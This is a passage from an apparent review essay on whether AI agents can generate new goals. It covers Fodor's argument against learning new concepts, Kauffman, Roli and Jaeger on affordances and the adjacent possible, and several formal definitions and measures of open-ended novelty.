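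This escapes the finite bound, but Hegelich and colleagues concede that Gödel's theorem shows only that the sequence can continue, not that its steps amount to progress. A short program could continue it through a more sophisticated form of counting, by repeatedly adding an axiom that the current system is consistent.

They also prove a limit on what any fixed program can do without outside information. Suppose a program and its starting data take up a million bits. Anyone who has those bits and the number n can reproduce the first n stages of the program's history, and n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits to write down. If each stage had to add 10 bits of information that nobody could compute from the earlier stages, the history would contain at least 10n bits. After a little over 100,000 stages, that would exceed the number of bits needed to reproduce the history, so the program cannot keep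 adding information at that rate. Adding levels to the program or connecting a finite number of such programs does not remove the limit, because the result is still one fixed program.

Unpredictable novelty of this kind has to come from outside the system, for example from a camera or a conversation, but the source need not make the agent's goals more its own. A Geiger counter's clicks are unpredictable, so an agent that used them to choose its goal spaces would meet the requirement for as long as the counter ran, without having a reason for any of its choices.

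## Fodor's puzzle: can a goal contain a concept the agent lacked?

Hegelich and colleagues want agents to keep extending the language in which they state their purposes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that learning can never extend a mind's language. He was writing about human concepts such as "dog" and "carburetor", but most goals contain concepts too. If he is right, an agent cannot learn to have a goal that requires a concept it lacks.

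### The argument of 1975

In a classic psychology experiment, people see shapes of various sizes and colours, hear which ones are "daxes", and try to work out what the word means. Suppose a dax is anything small or red. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, use experiments like this to explain the argument of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
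2. To test a hypothesis, the learner has to represent it.
3. The correct hypothesis has the same content as the concept, so the learner can already represent that content.
4. So testing hypotheses does not give the learner the concept.

The experiment changes only the learner's confidence that "dax" means small or red. In models that treat learning as updating probabilities, the probabilities always add up to 1, which Perfors and colleagues (2010) call a "law of conservation of belief" in their tutorial on these models. If "small" falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the other hypotheses in the space share the 0.3 it lost, and a hypothesis outside the space gets nothing.

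In 1975 Fodor aimed this argument mainly at primitive concepts, which have no simpler concepts as parts. Nobody can state a hypothesis about a primitive concept without using that concept. A learner can combine primitives in new ways, but this doesn't expand what the mind can express, just as writing a Python program doesn't expand what Python can express. Fodor allowed that a pill or a blow to the head might give someone a new primitive concept, but he denied that this would be learning, because the experience would not be evidence for anything.

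### From carburetors to every concept

How much this rules out depends on how many concepts are primitive. In a 1981 essay, Fodor concluded that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is primitive, because attempts to define such concepts had failed. He also rejected the idea that a concept is a prototype, or typical example, because prototypes do not combine as concepts do. For example, a typical brown thing and a typical cow do not combine into a typical brown cow. It followed that the concept "carburetor" is innate and experience can only trigger it, though Fodor added that he was "not convinced" himself.

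The essay allowed that complex concepts might be learned. A mind might hold a combination such as "small or red" only as a hypothesis, separate from the rest of its thinking, and begin using it generally once the evidence supported it.

Fodor withdrew this exception in *LOT 2* (2008). To test whether certain things are the green or triangular ones, you have to think of things as green or triangular, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. He had made the same point at a symposium transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), where he argued that even if "bachelor" just means "unmarried man", learning it requires thinking about unmarried men, so the learner already had the concept.

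The revised argument assumes that being able to think about something is enough to have a concept of it. Many psychologists instead equate having a concept with a skill, usually sorting things correctly. Fodor replied that people sort things by thinking about which ones belong together, so the skill depends on the concept.

Fodor also stopped inferring that unlearned concepts are innate. In *LOT 2* he suggested that people learn a stereotype of, say, doorknobs, and that the brain then produces the concept by a process that psychology cannot explain.

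### The parallel with goals

Fodor did not apply his argument to goals, but a sceptic could construct a parallel one:

1. To adopt a goal, an agent has to represent it.
2. An agent can represent only what its representational system can express.
3. Learning cannot extend what that system can express.
4. So every goal that an agent could ever learn to adopt was in its goal space from the start.

Rule and Piantadosi describe fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which people jump onto a pole standing in a canal and ride it to the far bank. A reader who had never heard of the sport can now aim to win a contest. According to the parallel argument, that goal was already in the reader's goal space, because it is built from familiar concepts such as "canal" and "pole".

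The conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, which comes from Fodor's 1975 argument. The premise is true of the arm with the ball, because training cannot add a block's position to the arm's coordinates.

The 2008 argument is harder to apply to goals. According to that argument, hypothesis testing is circular because a learner must represent a hypothesis before confirming it. But an agent does not have to confirm a goal before adopting it. It can form a goal for the first time and adopt it in the same moment, so the need to represent the goal does not show that the agent had it earlier. For complex goals, the sceptic can make only the weaker claim that the agent's system could already express them.

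### Learning without testing a hypothesis

In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) reject both halves of Fodor's case, arguing that hypothesis testing is not circular and that much learning does not involve it.

Their example of testing a concept without circularity is a student of Scottish country dancing who missed the class on a dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches the others, forms an idea of the sequence and corrects her mistakes until only one move is missing. When she spots that move, she is sure of the whole sequence before she has put it together in her mind. The evidence came first, so she did not need the finished concept to weigh it. If she had been less sure and kept watching, she would have formed the concept before she finished learning it, which is not circular either.

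Other people learn complex concepts without testing anything. For example, someone who knows about swans and the colour black might see a black swan for the first time, or a cook might hear a friend describe a new pasta sauce. Each can then form a goal they had never represented before, such as making the sauce. But all the parts of these new concepts were already familiar, so the cases don't count against premise 3.

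To challenge premise 3, Margolis and Laurence need an example of a learned primitive concept. They had complained in *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) that most replies stayed too close to Fodor's framing to explain how anyone could learn one. Their own explanation borrows Fodor's theory of meaning, on which "zebra" refers to zebras because zebras reliably bring the concept to mind. A person who meets zebras records their shape, stripes and movement, and assumes that they share some hidden nature that explains these features. A horse in poor light may also bring "zebra" to mind, but the person will withdraw the label on finding out what the animal is. This links the concept to zebras in the way Fodor's theory requires, without the person ever testing a hypothesis about what "zebra" means. On their account, the person learns "zebra" through an innate readiness to form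 concepts of animal kinds.

Fodor objected that such a person learns a theory about zebras and merely acquires the concept as a result. The theory need not even be sensible, since ancient Greeks who thought stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens could still think about stars. Margolis and Laurence replied that strange cases are weak evidence about ordinary ones, just as penguins do not show that birds cannot fly. When Fodor asked them to define learning, they pointed out that he had long argued that hardly any ordinary concepts have definitions. They added that his argument also undermines his own theory, because if all learning is hypothesis testing, and hypothesis testing is circular, then nobody can learn a stereotype of a doorknob either.

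Margolis and Laurence seem to have the stronger argument, but whether the person learned the concept "zebra" or only acquired it hardly matters for goals. Either way, they can now aim to photograph a zebra. If the concept is primitive, they could not have stated that goal using any combination of their earlier concepts. Premise 3 would then hold only as a claim about the word "learning".

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the psychologist Susan Carey gives a simpler example of learning without hypotheses. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation as north. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later used that point to set their course. The nestling's brain holds no list of possible norths to choose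 from. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the birds may only be tuning a representation they were born with. If so, a bunting resembles the arm with the ball, whose new targets are all of one kind.

### How children learn to count

Carey's main example is number. Infants have a rough sense of quantity, but they cannot use it to tell 10 from 11. They can also track up to three individual objects at a time. Toddlers also understand some words for quantity, such as "a" and "some". None of these abilities lets a child represent exactly seven. In Carey's account, children acquire that concept as follows.

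1. Soon after their second birthday, they memorize "one, two, three, four" and so on as a list. At first it means no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would.
2. They learn that "one" applies to a single thing and take all the other number words to mean roughly "some". "Two" follows seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four".
3. They notice that when they count three things, they finish on the word they already use for three things.
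4. They draw an analogy between moving to the next word on the list and adding one more thing, and extend it to the rest of the words they know.

Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The number words begin as placeholders, symbols whose only meaning comes from their relations to one another, and get their numerical content later. American middle-class children complete the process a year and a half to two years after they start reciting the list.

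Bootstrapping matters for goals because children at the second stage cannot produce the right number of objects for a number word they have not yet worked out. A child who can say "six" may be unable to aim at fetching exactly six blocks. This weakens premise 1 of the parallel argument, because the child could perhaps still adopt "fetch six" as a goal and find out later what would satisfy it, as someone might resolve to master a subject they cannot yet describe.

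Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, argues that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is meant to explain. To use the analogy, a child has to understand it, which means grasping the idea of one more thing and applying it at every point in the list. A mind that can do that could arguably have expressed "six" already. Rey distinguishes possessing a concept, which only requires the potential to use it one day, from manifesting it, which means having it available for thought now. In these terms, bootstrapping may help a child manifest "six", but she has possessed the concept since birth.

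Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty", because even someone who thinks babies are born with no concepts would agree that they have the potential to acquire the ones they end up with. She also thinks Rey has no evidence for his assumption that possessed concepts are already in the mind before they are used. But she concedes that if infants turned out to have enough logic to construct the whole numbers, she would stop claiming that learning to count increases expressive power. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children learn numbers by this kind of analogy and looks for other ways language could help.

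The goal of fetching exactly six blocks is therefore new in the sense that the child could not have pursued it before. It may also be new in a stronger sense, if her earlier concepts could not have expressed it. That depends on what logic infants have, which psychologists do not yet know.

### Counting as a program

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a model that fits Fodor's premises and still learns to count. By Carey's account, it starts with concepts for sets of one, two, three and four things, the order of the number words, and some logical operations, including "if", removing a thing from a set, and recursion, which lets a program use itself as a step. The researchers gave the model sets of one to ten things labelled with the right words. It searched for a program that produced those words, favoring short programs and penalizing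 recursion.

After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, the model arrived at this program:

- If the set contains one thing, answer "one".
- Otherwise, take one thing away, run this program on the rest, and answer with the word after the one it gives.

Given three cups, the program removes one cup at a time until it reaches a set of one. It answers "one" for that set, so it answers "two" for the set of two and "three" for the full set.

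The model went through stages like a child's. It learned the small numbers in order, then jumped to a rule that covered all ten, but it had every part of that rule from the start. Carey accepts that children could in principle learn this way but objects that the researchers assumed, without evidence, that young children have all these logical tools.

If children do learn this way, they discover a goal such as fetching exactly nine cups within a space they already had. This is a modest kind of novelty, but it can still take a lot of work. The model's initial concepts did not specify which of thousands of programs would count correctly.

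### Latent and explicit spaces

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that any learner must have a built-in hypothesis space in the same sense that Bayesian models do. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, similarly says everyone should accept that induction requires a hypothesis space.

A space can be built in without anyone having looked through it, as XLand's was. A learner's latent space holds everything it could represent, while its explicit space holds only what it has represented and can now use. Margolis and Laurence discuss Steven Pinker's comparison of the mind to a typewriter, which can produce endless pages of English but not one character of Tamil. The latent space corresponds to every page the typewriter could produce, and the explicit space to the pages somebody has typed. A goal that is only latent cannot guide what an agent does, just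 as nobody can read or correct a page that hasn't been typed.

Chance can widen the gap between the two spaces. Rule and Piantadosi describe an argument by the philosopher Michael Deigan about learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner might draw a hypothesis today and not again for years, so it cannot reliably think of that hypothesis until it has drawn and labeled it. Deigan concludes that the learner lacked the concept until then.

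Rule and Piantadosi themselves replace the question of whether a learner has a concept with a question of degree:

degree of possession = T − R

Here T is the amount of information needed to specify the concept, and R is the part of it that the learner must get from outside. They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. A word processor with an ordinary keyboard can produce the book, but the typist must supply nearly all the information, so the program's degree of possession is close to 0. Now suppose the program has nineteen unlabelled buttons that each print one chapter. The typist only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, or about 122 quadrillion, so picking one takes about 57 bits. This program possesses 99.99% of the book, although both programs can produce the same texts.

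On this measure, learning makes some concepts easier to reach. It can also make new ones reachable, because real minds have limited memory. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols cannot directly form a concept that needs six primitives. But if it first groups the primitives into two chunks of three and names each chunk, it can form the concept from two symbols. Fodor knew about such limits but thought them irrelevant to his argument, which was about minds with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi reply that a mind with unlimited resources and the ability to run any program would have no expressive power left to gain, so learning could not be a gain in expressive power.

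For goals, the practical limits surely matter more than Fodor allowed. To pursue a goal, an agent has to represent it with the memory and time it has. A goal that needed six symbols was expressible in theory, but the five-symbol mind could not represent it until its own learning made that possible.

### Does the argument single out machines?

Fodor was writing about people, but none of his premises depends on who built the learner. Rule and Piantadosi apply the same reasoning to neural networks. A network's design determines which settings its connections can take, and training only selects among them. By this standard, even HOLMES, which adds new goal spaces as it explores, stays within the range of networks its designers made possible.

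Alan Turing considered a similar puzzle about machines in 1950. A learning machine seems paradoxical because its rules must determine from the start how it will respond to anything that could happen to it, which seems to leave no room for the rules to change. Turing's answer, which applies equally well to a child, was that the rules that change in learning are ones "claiming only an ephemeral validity". The deeper rules, which govern how these change, stay the same.

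If Fodor's argument is sound, a sceptic cannot use it to deny machines something that people have. It also does not establish premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that a designer fixed the goal space, because it would show at most that something fixed it.

The argument does, however, show a large difference between machines. Better search, chunking or placeholders could never give the arm the goal of building a tower. The island agent that made a memorial for its lost ring could already express that idea in English, but nobody had suggested the goal to it, and it could not act on the goal until it formed the idea itself.

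## Can all possible goals be listed in advance?

Fodor's argument implies that every learner has a fixed space of possible goals, even if nobody ever searches it. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the philosopher Johannes Jaeger deny that living things have such a space. They think organisms, perhaps even bacteria, can use opportunities that nobody could have listed in advance, and that no computer program can do this. If they are right, premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that a designer fixed the goal space, describes a deep difference between machines and animals.

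### Affordances and the adjacent possible

An affordance is something that an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1960s. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give the examples of a step, which lets a person climb, and a locked door, which keeps them out. Affordances depend on the agent as well as its surroundings. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare how a paramecium and a porpoise move through water. A paramecium is a single cell, so small that water is like thick syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices this thickness and needs a streamlined body instead.

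The adjacent possible is Kauffman's term for everything that could happen next, given the current state of the world, and it changes with every step. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *What is consciousness?*, list some uses of a screwdriver, including tying it to a stick to spear fish, then renting out the spear for 5% of the catch. Renting out the spear becomes a possible next step only once somebody has made it.

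Jaeger, Riedl and their co-authors use these ideas to explain how an organism's goals change. Its goals determine which features of its surroundings count as opportunities or obstacles. Even a bacterium can face a conflict, for instance when sugar and a toxin lie in the same direction. The organism settles on one goal and one action, and the action changes its surroundings. New opportunities appear, old ones vanish, and the organism may revise its goals. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that possibilities arise as this process unfolds, so no predefined set could have contained them all.

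### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

The argument of Roli and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Any object has an indefinite number of uses.
2. The uses have no natural order.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another.
4. So nobody can list the uses in advance. The same goes for an organism's possible goals, because its goals and the uses it finds for things depend on each other.
5. An algorithm works by deduction within a predefined ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that its programmers supplied.
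6. So an algorithm cannot find a use that its ontology does not already contain or imply. Only organisms can.

Their main example is an engine block. It can serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. You can't infer from its use as a paperweight that its corners can crack coconuts. The number of uses is "indefinite" in the sense that nobody can say what it is, which doesn't mean it is infinite.

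A planning program could work out that the block cracks coconuts if it were given three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, breakable things break when they hit such corners, and coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues argue that the use would then already be in the program's ontology. They compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together in endless ways but only as their studs allow. Once someone adds tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be.

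In their view, learning from examples does not help. A program that sees many black ravens may conclude that all ravens are black, but only if it already has the categories "raven" and "black".

### Unlisted is not the same as out of reach

Premise 3 is true, but people don't deduce that the block can crack nuts from its use as a paperweight either. They notice that it is heavy and has hard corners. A program that measured weight and hardness and knew some general mechanics might find uses that its programmers never considered. Roli and colleagues could reply that those uses were implicit in the program's ontology. But if "implicit" covers that much, nothing a program finds could count as new, and the conclusion becomes true by definition.

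Premise 2 matters less than it seems to, because a list doesn't need a natural order. The names of a vet's patients have no natural order, but the vet can still list them alphabetically. A natural order would make the uses easier to search through.

The step to 4 is the weakest, because "list the uses" can mean printing a list that includes every use or printing the uses and nothing else. A short program can print every string of 35 letters and spaces. There are about 10⁵⁰ of them, and one is "crack a coconut on the engine block". If the program goes on to longer and longer strings, it will eventually print every use that anyone could describe in English. But a program may be unable to print only the uses. In mathematics, for example, no program can list exactly the computer programs that run forever, even though a program can list all computer programs.

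A goal space only has to contain the goals, even if they are mixed with gibberish, so a fixed generator can produce a goal that nobody listed. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (2022) gives the example of people sitting on stones and boxes, which don't look like chairs. A program with a list of chairs would not recognize a stone as a seat, but one that checked whether an object was flat, steady and about knee-high could, even if its programmer had never thought of stones.

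A defender could say that a string of letters isn't a goal until someone understands it. "Rent out the spear" would mean nothing to people with no idea of property. That is a serious point, but it brings back Fodor's question of how a mind gets new concepts, which the length or order of a list doesn't help answer.

Kauffman and Roli also draw a much stronger conclusion from the same premises. They argue that set theory does not apply to affordances because nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, and that without set theory there are no numbers or equations for affordances either. This doesn't follow, because demographers can estimate how many people will be alive in 2100 even though nobody can list them.

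### The robot and the coconut

Premise 5 fits a planning program that gets all its facts from its programmers. A robot also gets facts from its sensors. Each step of its program may follow strictly from the one before, but the steps start from readings that nobody had in advance.

Jaeger (2023) replies in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that people supply a robot's sensors and the code that interprets them, whereas a living thing builds its own sense organs. The supplied sensors and code do limit what a robot can detect, but it can still detect things its designers didn't foresee, just as a traffic camera can film a meteor.

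Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that must open coconuts with only an engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect something hard and sharp. It would then need some way to tell that this matters and that being able to push the block to the left does not. The solution may also take several steps. In Kauffman and Roli's version, the robot turns the block by 40 degrees, tips it to an angle of 24 degrees, picks up a coconut and drives it against a corner. The robot gets no sign that it is getting closer until the shell breaks, so it has to search blindly.

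The 2022 paper concludes from this example that the robot cannot do it, whereas Kauffman and Roli say only that it will "rarely" succeed, and after a very long time. The example supports only the weaker claim, and how rare success would be depends on the share of possible sequences that work. Suppose there are four steps with 100 options each, which makes 100 million sequences. If only one works, a robot that tries them at random will need about 100 million attempts on average. But Kauffman and Roli say that indefinitely many other ways of using the block would work too. If a million of the sequences worked, the robot would need about 100 attempts.

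The search need not be blind, either. The tool-using robots of Forestier and colleagues completed a similar chain of steps by practising with every object along the way, although their engineers had listed the objects for them. One of the agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island had no such list. Its goal was to get onto the Spire, the highest point. According to its notes, the rock could not be placed, but the agent tried again and succeeded. It carried the rock up a hill, climbed onto it, jumped and fell short. Then it threw a cube on top of the rock, added another, climbed the stack and jumped onto the Spire.

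That looks very much like what Roli and colleagues call jury-rigging, which they say algorithms cannot do. Later systems go further by making their own tools. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes language models that explore a simulated physical world and decide for themselves whether they need a tool, what to build and how to test a hypothesis with it.

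### A throw that nobody planned

Some island agents discovered a mid-jump throw, which surprised the island's designers. At first sight, this is exactly what Roli and colleagues rule out.

They can reply with the argument they use against Avida, a program in which digital organisms evolve. Avida's organisms can start to live on a "new" food source, but only because the programmers made it a possible food when they set up the simulation. Similarly, the island had a fixed physics engine and six commands, so the code determined how high every throw would go before the first agent arrived. The designers were surprised because they had not worked out the consequences of their code.

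This is right about the path of the block. But the hardness of iron and of coconut shells also determined that a coconut would crack against an iron engine block, long before anyone tried it. If fixed physics means that the agents found nothing new, then the same is true of the first person to open a coconut that way.

Kauffman can avoid this result because he denies that physics fixes what is possible for living things, but his position brings other commitments that are hard to accept. *Stuart Kauffman's metaphysics of the adjacent possible*, a critique of his theory, points out that he treats the living world as a non-physical domain, and that the theory commits him to downward causation (wholes acting on their own parts) and to the reality of mere possibilities. Kauffman and Roli add that people can see new uses because the mind is partly quantum, and they cite telepathy and experiments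 with random number generators as evidence. The 2022 argument does not rely on any of this, but without some account of how organisms escape the limits of physics, it is hard to see why those limits should apply only to programs.

The physics engine also cannot account for the agents' use of the ring as a basketball hoop, a necklace, a compass needle and a wishing well. For example, nothing in the engine represents a wish. The ideas presumably came from the language model's training text. Roli and colleagues would call them new combinations of old elements. That description is fair, but it also applies to a wine rack made from an engine block.

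### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger now puts more weight on a distinction between small and large worlds that he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote about it in 1954. In a small world, every problem is well defined. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he gives the example of chess, which has an astronomical number of possible moves, though the legal ones are clear in any position. In a large world, clues are scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and an agent has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. He believes organisms live in a large world, while a program can never leave the small world made up of its code, data and hardware.

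Jaeger and colleagues support this with a regress argument. Before an algorithm can work out which features matter in a given situation, someone has to define a space of features for it to search. Choosing that space is the same kind of problem, so it needs its own search space, and so on without end.

A bacterium escapes the regress only because it doesn't start from nothing. As they explain, evolution has already sorted good from bad through trial and error over countless generations, so the bacterium swims towards sugar out of inherited habit. Training might end the regress for a machine in the same way. Jaeger answers that nothing is good or bad for a machine, because it does not have to keep rebuilding itself to go on existing. That may be true, but it is a claim about where goals come from, and its truth doesn't depend on whether every possible goal can be listed.

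Something like the cycle of goals, actions and affordances also took place on the island. The agent that had reached the Spire later discovered how to make extra cubes with the rock. An hour after that, it decided to spell its name on the ground, which took 31 cubes, more than the original twelve. Its action had revealed an opportunity that made a new goal possible. Jaeger and colleagues would call this mimicry, since they accept that a program can imitate parts of the process but not that it can capture the whole.

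In the interview, Jaeger describes his position as an incompleteness argument about models. A living thing can always do something that the model left out, and then somebody has to extend the model. This is plausible, but a gap in our models of organisms does not show that machines can't find new uses for things. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, distinguish between modeling a system as a computation and claiming that the system is one. They think even a physical computer is not, strictly speaking, a computation. On that view, a robot is more than its program, much as an organism is more than a model of it.

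Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also weaken the comparison with Gödel's theorem that Jaeger and his colleagues often draw. Proofs that some physical questions are undecidable all rely on some kind of infinity, so they apply to idealized models, and nobody has shown that they apply to nature. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands still take seriously the possibility that minds are not computers.

Jaeger told Brain Inspired that his confidence comes from how current machines are designed, not from experiments. He also said that AI has made no progress since the 1950s on the frame problem, which is how to specify what is relevant to a goal at a given moment. That claim is hard to reconcile with an agent that wanted more height and went back to a mistaken note about a rock. His argument also depends on describing the design accurately, and "everything is well defined in advance" is a poor description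 of an agent that works from English notes it wrote itself. Jaeger does not rule out a device that could judge for itself what matters, but he expects it to be a long way off and to need hardware that maintains and manufactures itself, as cells do.

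## New according to whom: defining and measuring goal novelty

The mid-jump throw surprised the researchers who built the island, but it would not have surprised someone who had studied the simulator's code closely enough. Whether a goal counts as new likewise depends on what the person judging it already knows and which differences they care about. Recent definitions of open-endedness therefore refer to an observer, who may be a person or a program.

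### Two definitions

Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness for any process that generates tokens, such as goals or behaviours, over time. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates a token that is new to that observer. The process may repeat itself for years between new tokens, but there must always be another, so it must produce infinitely many distinct tokens.

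This definition lets each observer decide what "new" means. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it by prediction. Their observer watches a sequence of artifacts, which could again be goals, and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

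- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning now, there would always be a later artifact that they would predict even less well. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always improves the observer's predictions of later artifacts.

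### Three sequences of goals

Suppose an agent sets itself the goal of walking 1 metre, then 2 metres, then 3, and so on. Under Sigaud and colleagues' definition, this sequence is open-ended for a naive observer. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, whether it is open-ended depends on how the observer makes predictions. An observer who has worked out the rule predicts every later goal perfectly. Their error is always 0, so it neither rises nor falls, and the sequence meets neither of the definition's two conditions.

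Another observer never spots the rule and always expects the agent to repeat its latest goal. This observer makes the following errors:

| Goals seen so far | Error on the 6th goal | Error on the 10th goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 m | 7 m |
| 5 | 1 m | 5 m |

The errors grow along each row, so the goals are novel, and shrink down each column, so they are learnable. The error is always T − t, so this pattern continues forever. The two observers watch the same agent and both apply the definition correctly, but they reach opposite verdicts. Requiring learnability therefore rules out trivial sequences only for observers who are good enough at learning.

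Suppose the agent's goals are to type strings of random letters, each one letter longer than the last. With 26 equally likely letters, an observer who measures error in bits of surprise cannot do better than about 4.7 bits per letter. The goals are novel because the error keeps growing, from 47 bits for the 10th string to 470 for the 100th. They are not learnable, because earlier strings don't help the observer predict the letters in later ones. If every string had the same length, the goals would be neither learnable nor novel once the observer knew that the letters were random. Hughes and colleagues similarly note that television static soon stops being novel, while a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels never becomes learnable.

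A child's games come closer to what people mean by open-ended. A girl plays shop, then moves the shop onto a ship, then decides that the customers are pirates. Her father could hardly have predicted the pirates from the original shop, but they were less surprising once the shop was on a ship. Over the months, her games move further from anything he could have guessed at the start, and each one helps him understand the next.

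Even these games would probably fail the strict test. Learnability requires every observation to improve every later prediction, so the games would fail if the father learned nothing about some future game from a single afternoon. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the chance that a longer history fails to reduce the error stays below a small number, δ. They also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions only up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a successor to XLand, whose novelty starts to level off after about a month of training.

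### Can observers be brought to agree?

Hughes and colleagues accept that observers will disagree about what is novel. For example, AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy would never find AlphaZero's play novel. An expert can find it surprising and instructive, but an average player eventually stops learning from it because the style has become too strange.

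They suggest that all reasonable observers might still eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that uses every computable explanation and gives more weight to short ones. That would make open-endedness more objective but much less useful for judging agents, because an ideal predictor would eventually forecast almost every step of a fixed program that received no outside input, even one that would keep surprising people indefinitely.

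A different objection is that novelty and learnability do not show that an agent is improving at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, propose measuring useful information instead. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing at least in proportion to time.

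Infinitely many options are not enough to meet this standard. For an endless row of slot machines with independent average payouts, the average bit-equivalent after T pulls is at most log T, which is only about 20 bits for a million pulls. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example resembles an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by a fixed amount, up or down. The average switch lowers the reward by 1, but about 16% raise it, and the agent can turn on as many as it likes. It can always do better by finding more helpful switches, and finding each one takes new information.

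This definition fits an agent with a single reward function. An agent that chooses its own goals has a different reward function for each goal, so someone would first have to decide which achievements count as improvement.

### Variation, innovation and emergence

Prediction error makes novelty a matter of degree. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, instead distinguish three grades of novelty by what an observer must change to describe the new thing. The observer has a model of the kinds of things in the system and how they relate, and a meta-model, the set of concepts used to state such models, like the key to a map. The last column of the table applies the grades to the arm with the ball, for an observer whose model of the arm's goals contains only the ball's position at one moment.

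| Grade | What has to change | Example from Banzhaf and colleagues | The arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Only a value within the model | A finch's beak gets bigger | It aims at a new point |
| Innovation | The model | A new species joins an ecosystem | Its goals start to include a block's position |
| Emergence | The meta-model | Single cells form an animal | Its goals start to describe processes, such as tapping in waltz time |

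Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. The arm with endless targets and the agent that walks further and further don't meet this standard, even if an observer fails to spot the rule.

The grades resemble Boden's kinds of creativity, but they depend explicitly on the observer's model. If an observer's model of the arm already included the block's position, the arm's first goal about the block would be a variation. The mid-jump throw also gets two grades. In an engineer's model of the simulator's code, it only gave existing variables new values. In the researchers' model of what an agent's actions could do, it was an innovation because it added a relationship between the agent's speed and the block's height.

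Changing the terms in which goals are stated can also be pointless. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) propose that a new concept should meet two conditions. First, its definition and the solutions that use it should be shorter in total than the old solutions. Second, it should let the agent solve some tasks that the agent could not have solved before with the same amount of searching. Suppose ten building goals each require a 100-bit program, and defining "tower" takes 150 bits but cuts each program to 60 bits. The total falls from 1,000 bits to 750, so the concept meets the first condition.

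As written, their formula has a gap because it gives an unsolvable task an infinite length. If even one task was unsolvable before a concept was added, the old total is infinite. Any concept that makes every task solvable then counts as saving more length than its definition adds, however long that definition is. Comparing only the tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

Cao and Yang also describe a deeper problem, which they call the verifier gap. Some of a concept's value may lie in tasks that nobody can state until the concept exists, so judging it by a fixed set of existing tasks will tend to undervalue it. The gap is most serious for emergence, the grade of novelty that matters most to people who want agents to go beyond their designers' ideas.

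### Counting goals over time

The most direct way to measure goal novelty is to count an agent's distinct goals and plot the total against time. Sigaud and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the curve and considering the agent open-ended if the total keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, rather than approaching a constant.

A short run often isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose that after t hours one agent has found 10 × ln(1 + t) goals and a second has found 44t/(8 + t). After 10, 20 and 30 hours, the first has found about 24, 30 and 34 goals, and the second about 24, 31 and 35. The second agent is slightly ahead but will never reach 44 goals, while the first will eventually pass any number, although it will need about two and a half years to reach 100.

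The totals also depend on how finely researchers divide the goals. LMA3's 9,000 goals in a simulated kitchen included different wordings of the same act. The island study can instead undercount activities. Cloos and colleagues watched recordings of their agents, listed recurring activities, had a language model label each run from that list, and plotted how many different labels each agent had collected. They acknowledge that the fixed list limits how much diversity the count can detect. An activity missing from the list adds nothing to the total, and every curve must level off once an agent has collected all the labels, whatever it does next.

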